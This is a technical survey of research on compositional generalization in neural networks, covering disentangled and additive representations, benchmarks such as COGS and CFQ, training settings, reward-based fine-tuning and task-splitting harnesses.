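A full autoencoder could fail on a new combination because the encoder gives it the wrong code or because the decoder reconstructs it wrongly. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, investigated which happens in models whose disentanglement scores were typically above 0.95 on the training data. The encoders gave new combinations codes close to those of familiar ones, so a square on the right, for example, got much the same code as some other shape on the right. Encoders trained to output the true factor values directly, without reconstructing the image, made similar errors.

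These models' representations were therefore disentangled only on the training combinations. Their failure is compatible with Zheng and Lapata's explanation that the representation of a factor changes when the combination is new. It also confirms that a score computed on the training combinations can miss this fault, as in the earlier two-factor example. Only the result for the decoder with perfect inputs shows that a representation can stay disentangled on new combinations and still not be enough for compositional generalization.

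The models generalized well to some missing combinations, including those that paired a floor colour with a wall colour or an object's shape with a background colour. These factors affect different pixels, so the model can treat them separately. An object's shape affects the same pixels as its position and its colour, so a network has to learn how these factors jointly determine the picture. Montero and colleagues also tried a model with separate discrete and continuous codes and another designed around symmetries, and both failed on combinations of factors that affect the same pixels.

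### Does more disentanglement help at all?

A partly disentangled model might still generalize better than an entangled one. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained autoencoders without labels on a random 10% of all combinations. They froze each encoder, fitted a linear readout to 500 labelled pictures, and tested it on the other 90% of combinations.

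More pressure to disentangle made the readouts worse, and in most cases no pressure worked best. None of four standard disentanglement scores correlated positively with accuracy. Layers just before or after the compressed code often gave better results than the code itself. But the penalty that encourages disentanglement also limits how much information gets through, so the lost information may have made the readouts worse, rather than disentanglement itself.

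In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replied that the problem lies in giving each factor a single number. They built two versions of each of four models, one with a number for each factor and one with a vector. The table shows a disentanglement score (DCI) and the accuracy of a simple readout on new combinations of 3D shapes.

| Model | DCI, number | DCI, vector | Accuracy, number | Accuracy, vector |
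|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE, a structured autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT, a Transformer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Vectors raised accuracy in all four models, but the disentanglement score fell in three of them, so better disentanglement can't explain the gain. A simpler explanation is that vectors carry more information. An ordinary autoencoder with no pressure to disentangle also generalized better when Yang and colleagues made its code larger. Among vector-based models of the same type, the more disentangled ones tended to have higher classification accuracy, but this pattern didn't appear when the readout had to predict a factor's numerical value.

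A side experiment in the same paper may explain why so many studies find no correlation. Yang and colleagues started with a perfect code that stored the true value of each factor in its own unit. When they mixed all the units by multiplying the code by a random matrix, the DCI score dropped from 0.99 to 0.18, but accuracy on new combinations stayed at 100%. When they instead rescaled and shifted the original code differently for the training and test pictures, the DCI score stayed at 0.99, but accuracy fell to 75%. The DCI score therefore drops when units are mixed, even though a linear readout can undo the mixing, and it does not reflect changes in the code between familiar and new combinations, which a linear readout can't correct. So the null results of Xu and colleagues are weak evidence about the kind of entanglement that should affect generalization to new combinations.

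### Drawing a spot from two coordinates

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) traced what happens after a network receives disentangled inputs. Their network gets two coordinates, x and y, through separate sets of units and has to draw a blurred spot at that point in an N by N image. The training set leaves out every spot in a central square, but the spots outside the square still cover every value of x and every value of y.

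The network failed inside the square. Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the coordinates, from one unit for each possible value to just two units with graded activity, and none of them fixed the problem. In each case the network drew several spots at once. It had in effect retrieved remembered pictures with the right x and others with the right y, and added them together:

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average y) + D(average x, y)

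Here D is the network's drawing, and the averages are taken over the coordinates seen in training. The drawing contained the right coordinates, but the network had not combined them into one spot.

This fits the arithmetic of the task. A spot's brightness at each pixel is the product of two bell curves, one across the picture and one down it. The product is large only where both curves are large, whereas adding the curves would produce a cross, because the sum is fairly large wherever either curve is. The network therefore can't carry an additive code for x and y unchanged all the way to the picture. Some layer has to make the coordinates interact, and the network has to learn an interaction that also works for pairs it has never seen.

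To follow the coordinates through the network, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activations move when x changes slightly and when y does. If gₓₓ and g_yy are the squared lengths of these two movements and gₓ_y is their dot product, then

factorization = 1 − |gₓ_y| / (gₓₓ + g_yy)

The score is 1 when the movements are perpendicular and 0.5, its minimum, when they are parallel and equally long. It fell gradually with depth, as did the accuracy of linear readouts of x and y. The layers stretched and squeezed the space most around the missing square. The later layers had entangled factors that were separate in the input. A score of 1 doesn't rule out interaction between the factors, though, because a correct picture of a spot scores 1 even though they interact strongly in it.

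Liang and colleagues found two repairs. The first changes the architecture so that the network turns each value of x and each value of y into its own N by N picture before combining them. This network still memorized particular pairs until the researchers added two penalties. One favoured pictures made from very few basic patterns, and the other penalized variation within those patterns, which discouraged the network from picking out individual positions. The picture for each value of x then became a vertical stripe, and the picture for each value of y became a horizontal one. The network could now draw spots even when the missing region was a corner, which requires going beyond the range of the training data rather than filling a gap within it. The penalty on variation accounted for most of the improvement, but using both penalties gave the lowest error on new pairs.

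The other repair changes only the training data. Liang and colleagues added pictures of single stripes, one for each of the N values of x and the N values of y. A network trained only on these 2N pictures drew two crossing stripes for a new pair. After further training on a small number of ordinary spots, it learned to keep only the place where the stripes cross. The amount of training data needed grew as N³ with spots alone, but only in proportion to N with both stripes and spots.

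Both repairs make the network represent each factor separately in the output space. They also nearly supply the solution, since stripes are the right building blocks for spots. Finding the building blocks for a less artificial task would be harder, and Liang and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to Transformers or to language.

### When adding is enough

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, gave a theory of success and failure for kernel models, which predict by comparing a new input with every training example:

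f(input) = Σᵢ wᵢ K(input, exampleᵢ)

K is the similarity between two representations. The representations stay fixed, and training sets only the weights w. According to the theory, there are several ways a model can fail to generalize compositionally even when its representations are disentangled.

The case of two factors is short enough to work out. Suppose K is 1 for identical combinations, s for combinations that share one factor, and 0 for combinations that share none. A new combination of values p and q cannot share both with any training example. So

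f(p, q) = s × (sum of the weights of examples with p) + s × (sum of the weights of examples with q)

Given a new combination of p and q, the model can only add a value for p to a value for q. This is enough to name one of the factors, but not to draw a spot.

It is also not enough for judging whether two symbols are the same. Suppose the pairs aa, bb, ab and ba are all new, and a positive output means "same". The formula implies that f(aa) + f(bb) equals f(ab) + f(ba). A correct model would make the left side positive and the right side negative, so this model must get at least one of the four pairs wrong.

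Even naming a factor can go badly if part of the representation is specific to each combination. Let A and B each be +1 or −1, leave out (−1, −1), and train the model to output A exactly on the other three. Its output for the missing case is

f(−1, −1) = −2s² / (1 − 2s²)

An additive code that gives every factor value its own perpendicular vector has s = 0.5 and produces the correct output, −1. The output shrinks to −0.47 if s is 0.4 and to −0.14 if s is 0.25. The model fits its training data perfectly in all three cases. The sign also stays correct, so a classifier would pass the test, but as s falls, a smaller disturbance would be enough to change its answer.

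A network that changes its representations during training can escape these limits, as Liang and colleagues' repaired networks did. Still, the theory separates the question of whether the code is additive from the question of whether the task allows the answer for a new combination to be a sum. The word "disentangled" tends to merge the two.

### What an additive code makes possible

With an additive code, a classifier can learn to name factors from few combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) consider two factors with n values each. They prove that if the code is additive and the vectors for the different values are as independent as possible, a linear classifier that has seen each value in two combinations can classify all the other combinations correctly.

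The reason is easiest to see by subtraction. The code for a red circle minus the code for a red square gives the change from square to circle. Add that change to the code for a blue square and the result is the code for a blue circle. If the training combinations link all the colours and shapes in one chain, these steps reach every cell of the grid. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 combinations would cover all 10,000. (If the chain falls into two separate pieces, the subtraction no longer relates one piece to the other.)

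The difficulty is getting a network to learn such a code. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on different shares of the possible combinations and measured how much of the variation in the hidden states an additive code could explain. They describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Factors hard to decode | Near chance |
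| Roughly 25–75% | Factors decodable, additive structure only beginning | 60–80% |
| Over about 75% | Mostly additive (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

Two combinations per value would be enough for a network that already had an additive code, but these networks developed one only after training on most of the grid, when few new combinations were left. More pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. With three values per factor and one combination for each value, accuracy was 60–80 points lower on new combinations than on trained ones, even with four times as many training images. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training.

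These experiments don't show whether broad coverage produces an additive code that then makes generalization possible, or produces the code and generalization independently. Zheng and Lapata's account, in which sparse coverage and a shared encoding together cause entanglement, would predict the same pattern.

### A proof that additive codes are necessary

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues argue in the opposite direction. They assume that a model with a fixed encoder and a linear readout generalizes, and ask what its representation must then look like. Their definition of generalization has three requirements:

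- Divisibility: for every combination of factor values, some region of the representation space makes the readout give exactly those values.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations names every factor correctly on all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every factor value.

The theorem covers k factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent with the usual classification loss. The permitted training sets are either all sets with just over half of the combinations, or all sets of k + 1 combinations in which one is an anchor and each of the others differs from it in a single factor. If the three requirements hold, the code must be additive, and the change in the vector from flipping one factor must be perpendicular to the change from flipping any other.

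The proof relies on gradient descent leading to a maximum-margin readout, whose boundary depends only on the training points nearest to it. If every permitted training set has to give the same answers, every point must be among the nearest, so all points with the same value of a factor lie at the same distance from that factor's boundary. Changing the other factors then moves a point only parallel to the boundary. Flipping a factor therefore always adds the same vector, which is perpendicular to the changes produced by flipping the other factors.

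A readout trained on an additive code can fail on a new combination if the factors' directions are not perpendicular. Suppose A and B are again +1 or −1, but are stored as (A + B, B). A then contributes along (1, 0) and B along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A maximum-margin readout of A, trained on three of the four combinations, classifies the fourth correctly if it is (A, B) = (+1, +1) or (−1, −1). If (+1, −1) is left out, the boundary falls where the first unit equals 1. The first unit is 0 for the missing combination, so the readout wrongly outputs −1. Leaving out (−1, +1) causes the mirror-image error. With the plain code (A, B), whose directions are perpendicular, the readout succeeds whichever combination is left out.

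Uselis and colleagues prove the converse, so under these conditions an additive, perpendicular code is necessary and sufficient. They also show that linear readouts need at least k dimensions to identify k factors, however many values each factor has.

The theorem reaches a strong conclusion because it makes strong assumptions. One is stability, which requires a model to give identical probabilities after training on different sets of combinations. A real model trains once, on one set, and nobody checks whether it meets this requirement. Without stability, the conclusion fails, as with the earlier two-factor code with a weak interaction, which was not additive but still let its readout decode the missing case. The theorem also doesn't cover codes like those in Chaabouni and colleagues' game, because a recurrent network reads them instead of a linear classifier. The theorem describes what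 a representation needs to be reliable across many training sets, which is more than a single benchmark tests.

### How additive are trained vision models?

Uselis and colleagues tested how close existing models come, using CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures with text, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. For each factor value, they averaged the representations of all the pictures with that value. For each combination of values, they added the averages and compared the sum with the real representation, considering only the directions that the readouts use.

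The sums explained about 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Changes in different factors were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Trained models thus have part of the predicted structure, but the factors still interact a good deal.

On all three datasets, models with more additive codes were also more accurate on new combinations, and an untrained network had both the least additive code and the lowest accuracy. Uselis and colleagues measured accuracy by training linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and testing them on combinations not used in training. The pattern held when the share used for training ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%.

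This is better evidence than most of the correlations with disentanglement scores. The measure captures interaction between factors and includes the combinations missing from the readout's training data, whereas Conklin and Smith's correlation for sequence models was computed on training combinations alone. But the models differ in size, data and training method, any of which could improve both the code and the accuracy. The result is also partly circular, because a linear readout transfers more easily across an additive code almost by definition. And the combinations were withheld only from the readout's training data, so the encoders' pretraining data may well have included many of the "new" ones.

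### From pictures to sentences

These results don't carry over directly to sentences, because a sentence is not a list of factor values. If a model represented "John loves Mary" as the sum of one vector per word, "Mary loves John" would get the same representation. The sum loses the order of the words and which name fills which role.

One solution is to use different vectors for John as the one who loves and John as the one who is loved. Every factor is then a role, and the names are its values. But a model trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject has no vector for it as an object. Uselis and colleagues' theorems assume that every factor value occurs in training, so they wouldn't apply to this case, which is one of the main tests in *COGS*.

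A sequence model keeps a separate hidden state for each token, so the state for a noun could instead be the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for its role. "Hedgehog" as an object would then be a new combination of two familiar values, and the theorems could apply to each token separately. Researchers can measure whether trained encoders store words and roles this way by using the same averages that Uselis and colleagues computed for pictures.

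Recursion is harder to accommodate. The representation of a phrase nested three deep must mark either its depth or the noun it attaches to. If the model stores depth as a factor and training stops at two levels, the third level is a new value rather than a new combination of familiar values. This corresponds to the most difficult picture test by Montero and colleagues, in which no shape appeared in the right half of the picture during training. All their models failed it, including the decoder with perfect inputs. The results on additive codes therefore apply mainly to lexical generalization and provide little evidence about deeper nesting.

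The difference between factors that share pixels and factors that don't may have a counterpart in language. In a *COGS* formula, the verb determines some symbols and the nouns determine others, much as floor and wall colour affect different pixels. In French, the form of an adjective depends on both the adjective and the gender of the noun, so two factors determine one word. If the analogy holds, models should make more errors on new combinations when the factors determine the same word. Zheng and Lapata's toy experiment doesn't fit this pattern. The network made many errors even though each label depended on one relation symbol, but sequence length may have contributed to the errors.

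Liang and colleagues' stripes also have a counterpart in training a model on each word by itself. Lake and Baroni did this with "jump", and their networks failed on almost all the composed commands. The comparison isn't exact, because Liang and colleagues supplied stripes for every value of both coordinates, while "jump" was the only verb that never appeared in a longer command. But it suggests that showing a model one factor in isolation doesn't always enable it to combine that factor with others.

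Montero and colleagues' experiment, which gave a decoder perfectly disentangled inputs, would be easy to repeat with sentences. For *COGS*, a researcher could replace the encoder with fixed vectors, each the sum of a word vector and a role vector, and train only the decoder to produce the formula. If the decoder still failed on "hedgehog" as an object, entanglement in the encoder could not fully explain the complete model's errors. If it succeeded where the complete model fails, the encoder would be the likely source of those errors.

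## Ruling out other causes of the failure

A model can fail on new combinations even if its hidden states represent the factors separately. Its training may have ended too soon, or its decoder may not know how to finish a long output. These causes are alternatives to entanglement. Others, such as training data with too few combinations, may cause failure by entangling the hidden states, in which case a successful fix supports Zheng and Lapata's explanation. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of cause from accuracy alone. They also have to measure the hidden states before and after the fix, which few studies have done.

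### Stopping time, scale and position

Kim and Linzen's Transformer got 35% of the *COGS* generalization set right. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, got 81% from a standard Transformer by changing how they set it up and trained it.

Much of the gain came from training for longer. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Their held-out data were ordinary sentences, and networks learn to handle those long before their accuracy on new combinations levels off. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code, accuracy rose to 65%. With early stopping on and only the random seed changed, from 1 to 2, accuracy had been 2.5%.

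The scale of the input vectors also mattered, because a large position vector can outweigh the word's own vector. Accuracy was 62% with both vectors unscaled and 80% with smaller position vectors, although both versions scored 100% on ordinary sentences.

Relative positions helped the Transformer end its output at the right point. In one version of Lake and Baroni's commands, the training outputs had at most 26 actions and the test outputs had more. A Transformer with absolute positions got 30% right. With relative positions and the same weights in every layer, it got 100%. In the original version, with a limit of 22 actions, the best score was 20%. But 80% of the test commands in that version also contain combinations missing from training, so a network that solved all the commands that were merely longer, and no others, would score 20%.

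The same changes did almost nothing for CFQ, where average accuracy on the three hard splits was 20%, against 19% before. Poor training therefore explains many of the early failures on *COGS* but not those on CFQ. (Better training of the baseline also removed part of Dangle's lead on translation.)

Csordás and colleagues didn't measure hidden states, so longer training could have worked by disentangling them. The closest evidence comes from Conklin and Smith, whose networks represented individual words less regularly as they began to generalize on CFQ. A researcher could test this by saving copies of a network at intervals after it has mastered ordinary sentences and measuring the interaction between word and role in each copy. If accuracy on new combinations rose while the interaction stayed the same, stopping training too early would be a separate cause of the failure.

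### A decoder that can't write the answer

In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) compared many Transformer designs on 12 tasks and raised average accuracy from 14% to 53%. Their most relevant experiment replaced the decoder with classifiers on top of the encoder. The classifiers gave each input word five tags, including its parent in the sentence and its relation to that parent. A fixed program then built the *COGS* formula from the tags. For "the cake on the table", the tags for "table" would include "cake" as the parent and `on` as the relation.

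The best overall score for an encoder-decoder was 52%. The table compares the best tagger with two other encoder-decoders. One is basic, and the other is modified to use relative positions, shared weights and a decoder that can copy input words.

| *COGS* test | Basic encoder-decoder | Modified encoder-decoder | Best tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier on a subject | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Deeper prepositional phrases | 0.3% | 0% | 68% |
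| Deeper "that" clauses | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Verbs that change from active to passive | 60% | 0% | 95% |
| Verbs learned alone, then used after "to" | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| All 21 types | 28% | 48% | 78% |

Ontañón and colleagues suggest that the encoder can parse these sentences but the decoder can't write out the result. The three structural tests are the best evidence for this, since the basic encoder-decoder handled most of the passive verbs. If they are right, the failure may come from the decoder rather than from entanglement in the encoder. The tagger also avoids several known flaws of the *COGS* output format, and it always produces the right number of tags for the sentence.

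However, the tagger's encoder was trained on a different objective, so its hidden states may have differed from those of the encoder-decoder model, and nobody compared them. A fairer test would freeze the encoder of a failed encoder-decoder model, fit the tag classifiers to its hidden states using only training sentences, and apply them to the new combinations. Correct tags would show that the encoder did not cause the failure.

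None of the designs in the main comparisons scored above 2% on the "jump" test, so better position vectors, larger models and shared weights don't make up for a verb that appears only on its own in the training data.

### Smaller weights and stronger decay

Two ordinary training settings do appear to affect how a network represents its factors. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the initial weights and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation

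d^(−γ)

where d is the number of inputs to a layer. For a layer with 768 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the standard deviation from about 0.036 to 0.005.

The network had to apply two operations in turn to a number, using four symbols that stood for +5, +1, −2 and −8. For example, 23 followed by the symbols for +5 and +1 gives 29. Training covered 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, leaving out −2 followed by −8 and −8 followed by −2.

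With large initial weights, the networks did badly even on new examples of the trained pairs. With intermediate weights, they got those examples right but failed on the unseen pairs. With small weights, they got the unseen pairs right too, and stronger weight decay had a similar effect. Both unseen pairs subtract 10, and no trained pair does, so the networks can't have copied the answer from an equivalent pair.

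Zhang and colleagues then looked inside two-layer networks. They blocked information about the second symbol and compared the resulting vectors for inputs with the same intermediate value, such as 23 + 5, 27 + 1, 30 − 2 and 36 − 8, which all give 28. These vectors had little in common in the networks that failed on unseen pairs but were similar in the networks that succeeded, so the successful networks depended less on context.

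Small weights therefore seem to help partly by reducing entanglement. This also fits the earlier point that simplicity bias should help with recombination, since the networks most strongly biased toward simple solutions did best. But the evidence comes from one unseen pair and its reverse, and all the functions tested add to a number. Small initial weights and strong weight decay also raised accuracy on *COGS* and on the "turn left" commands, but Zhang and colleagues did not examine hidden states in those experiments.

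To check this, a researcher could keep the small weights and add the reversed penalty proposed earlier, which rewards interaction between factors. If accuracy then fell on the unseen pairs but not on the trained pairs, that would mean the small weights had helped by keeping the factors separate.

### Familiar functions in disguise

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can pass a test of new combinations without recombining anything. For example, one function might keep only the vowels in a string, and another might return the string's most frequent letter. Applying both to "banana" gives "a" in either order. A network that has learned one order as a single function can therefore get the other order right for every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel.

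They call such sequences composition equivalent, and counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of random strings. They trained small GPT-2-style networks to predict only the final output of sequences of six functions, drawn from a set of six string functions. Accuracy on new sequences was 4% when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% when all of them were. When they raised the threshold for equivalence to 95% of strings, accuracy without equivalent training sequences appeared to be 84%, because many test sequences still had weaker equivalences to training sequences.

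Another experiment used sequences built from six random lookup tables, so two different sequences were practically never equivalent. Networks trained on final outputs got exactly 0% of new sequences right, even with only two tables per sequence, while networks trained to write out every intermediate result were nearly perfect.

The contrast between 0% and near-perfect accuracy is compatible with entanglement. When a result is written as a token, every later step starts from the same learned vector for that token, whichever function produced it. A result that stays in the hidden state could have a different vector for each function. But a network trained only on final outputs may compute no intermediate result at all, so there would be nothing to entangle at that point. Pruthi and colleagues report only accuracies, which fit both explanations. An interchange intervention, which copies part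 of the hidden state from another input, could help decide between them. If the output changed as though the first table had returned something else, the network must have computed an intermediate result.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama3-8B, to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other programs that computed the same functions, but hardly at all when those functions were missing. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this, so the model wasn't simply matching names to outputs.

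### Which combinations the training data cover

Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, meaning how well the positions and neighbours of each function in training match those in the test. For each position, they compute

D = Σ q ln(q / p)

where p and q are a function's frequencies at that position in training and test. If a function comes first in 90% of training sequences but 10% of test sequences, and a single other function fills the remaining places, D for the first position is about 1.76. It would be 0 if the frequencies matched. As the average D over positions grew, accuracy fell steadily, and writing out intermediate results didn't prevent the decline. "Hedgehog" as an object in *COGS* is an extreme case of this mismatch.

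Ordinary networks can recombine well when their training coverage is broad enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks by adding together a few weight matrices from a fixed set of modules. They gave a plain feed-forward network an input and a description of the mixture, and it had to reproduce the mixed network's output. Its accuracy on held-out mixtures improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with a larger network. The number of training tasks it needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

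They also prove that a network can approximate all the mixtures with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Memorizing every mixture would take exponentially many neurons. The general solution therefore becomes much simpler than memorization as the set of modules grows.

The researchers examined hidden states, which Pruthi and colleagues did not. Each mixture combined at most three of 16 modules, and the researchers described it to the network in six ways. Three of these descriptions scrambled the information, so a linear readout could recover the mixture only partly or not at all.

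| Description of the mixture | Readout from description (R²) | Readout from third layer (R²) | Held-out mixtures (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Output of an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Scrambled intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| A few worked examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The networks had separated the modules by the third layer, and the readout worked on held-out mixtures. This is some of the best evidence that good coverage works by reducing entanglement. Uselis and colleagues also found that additive codes and accuracy on new combinations appeared together in image classifiers as coverage grew. But every network in the table generalized well, so the table can't show that a failing network would have kept the modules mixed.

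Making a model larger seems to help little if its training data doesn't cover the right combinations. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no noticeable gain on new combinations in a visual reasoning task when Transformers grew from 1 to 25 million parameters with the same 100,000 training samples. Redhardt and colleagues found that, for a model to generalize to new combinations, every module has to occur in training, and the modules can't be split into groups that are never combined with each other.

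To separate the effects of coverage and entanglement, a researcher should hold coverage fixed and test whether networks with more entangled states still make more errors. This can be done by comparing networks that differ only in their random seed.

### Functions that can't read each other's results

*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) compares networks on a task with eight symbols and 32 functions, each of which maps every symbol to a different one. The input is a symbol with a chain of up to six functions, and the network has to output the symbol that results from applying them. The functions are split into two groups. In one version of the task, each training chain uses functions from a single group, and the test chains alternate between groups. The other version reverses this. Both training sets include every function applied by itself to every symbol.

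| Model | Test chains alternate | Test chains use one group |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 100% | 95% |
| Transformer | 75% | 21% |
| Neural data router | 75% | 34% |

The neural data router is a modified Transformer that handles longer chains than those in its training data. On alternating chains, 8 of its 25 runs scored above 95% while others did much worse, even though all the runs used the same data and architecture.

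Csordás and colleagues compared the vectors that different functions produced for the same output symbol. In one failed run, the vectors for the symbol 6 formed two clusters, one for each group of functions. A function in the first group had never received a 6 in the second group's code, so it couldn't be expected to recognize one. In successful runs, all the functions used a single code for each symbol.

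The symbol 3 in the same failed run allowed a more detailed test. Some functions in the first group output 3 in a code that only they used, and the rest used the same code as the second group. When the researchers chained two functions, a 3 in the private code worked only if the next function was in the first group, while a 3 in the shared code worked with both groups.

Incompatible codes are therefore a case of context dependence, since the vector for a symbol depends on which function produced it, and they do not compete with entanglement as an explanation. The readout fails just where it should if Zheng and Lapata are right. Because the runs differ only in their random seed, this evidence is stronger than any comparison between Dangle and a Transformer, but it is still a correlation, and it comes from a task much simpler than language. A researcher could strengthen it with an intervention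 that replaces a private-code vector for 3 with the average shared-code vector in the middle of a failing chain. If the chain then gave the right answer, the code must have caused the error.

Another version of the task shows that the codes merge only when the training data contain a lot of overlap. Some functions followed both groups of symbols in training, which encouraged the network to use the same code for both. The network reached perfect accuracy only when 16 of the 32 functions followed both groups and each received about six of the eight symbols from both. Sentences have far more than eight possible parts, so few training sets would come close to this much overlap.

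### Rewarding whole outputs

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting each output symbol from the correct symbols before it. A model can do well at this by continuing with fragments that are common in the training data, even when the input sentence requires something else. That would be a fault in how the model chooses its output, and it could occur even if the model's representations kept the factors perfectly separate.

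In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested a different training signal. After some ordinary fine-tuning, the model writes eight answers to each training input and gets a reward for each answer that is entirely correct. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A second version gives partial credit for the right parts and the right structure. The table shows the better result from the two versions, next to older results from models without large-scale pretraining.

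| Test | Older result | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned / with rewards | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned / with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands with longer outputs | 20.8% (2017) | 11.9% / 23.4% | 18.4% / 22.7% |
| "Turn left" commands | 90.3% (2017) | 69.0% / 71.5% | 78.1% / 79.1% |
| *COGS* | 81% (2021) | 81.1% / 83.9% | 82.1% / 83.2% |
| CFQ, hard splits | 20% (2021) | 81.1% / 83.9% | 78.7% / 80.8% |

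Rewards helped on every test, but except on longer outputs the gains were at most three points. The older results make a more striking comparison. CFQ has gone from 20% to over 80%, though these models may have met the dataset in pretraining. On longer outputs, models with billions of parameters did about as well in 2026 as the best recurrent network of 2017, and on "turn left" they did worse. The *COGS* scores look respectable, but a model that got all 18 lexical types right and all three structural types wrong would score 86%. (Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.)

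Fu and Liu let the models answer several times and found that the correct answer was often among the attempts. On the third CFQ split, the fine-tuned Llama model got 77.9% right on the first attempt and 83.3% within ten. With rewards for parts and structure, it got 83.4% on the first attempt and 83.6% within ten. The rewards had mostly moved correct answers from later attempts to the first. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also contained more fragments that were common in the training data.

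So for about 5% of the questions on that split, the hidden states held enough information for the model to answer correctly at least once in ten attempts. The way the model chose its output could explain these failures instead of entanglement, although slightly entangled states could also have made the right and wrong answers nearly equally likely. On commands with longer outputs, about 76% of answers were still wrong after ten attempts, with or without rewards, so a poor ranking of answers explains little of that failure.

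Fu and Liu didn't examine hidden states either. Their reward training could change the whole network, so it would be useful to repeat it with everything frozen except the output layer. If the gain remained, that would show it can be achieved without changing the hidden states.

### Dividing the problem outside the network

Finally, a network may fail because it has to solve the whole problem at once. Least-to-most prompting, an early remedy published in 2023, has the model solve a series of easier subproblems in separate steps, without changing its weights. A program that manages calls to a model in this way is now known as a harness.

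*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps a long input in a file. The main model sees only parts of the file. It writes code that splits the file and passes the pieces to fresh copies of the model. This is meant to give every call a familiar kind of input, even when the whole task is new.

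When a model was trained in this harness on short tasks, its scores on tasks 2 to 64 times longer stayed close to its training scores. Without a harness, the same model did at least as well on many of the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones.

On eight harder benchmarks, the effect depended on the model.

| Setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
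| In the harness | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| In the harness, rewarded on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| In the harness, rewarded on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The harness lowered the older model's average score, so dividing a problem helps only if the model can divide it well. The best version of Qwen3.8-27B, trained on examples of good divisions, averaged 58.5 but scored only 15 on a set of difficult searches through mathematical documents.

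A harness can help even if entanglement causes the failure. It can spare the network from having to process a new combination, while the network's hidden states may remain as entangled as ever. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often wrote similar code for short and long tasks, but they didn't compare the models' hidden states. The results also don't show why dividing a task helps, because smaller pieces are both shorter and less mixed. To separate these explanations, a researcher could pad each piece with irrelevant text to the length of the original and test whether the benefit remains.

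Even the best version had trouble with several familiar tasks in a row. Zhang and colleagues picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and arranged them in sequences of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks didn't affect one another, it should have finished about 90% of the sequences, but it finished 55%. After further training to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it finished 77.5%.
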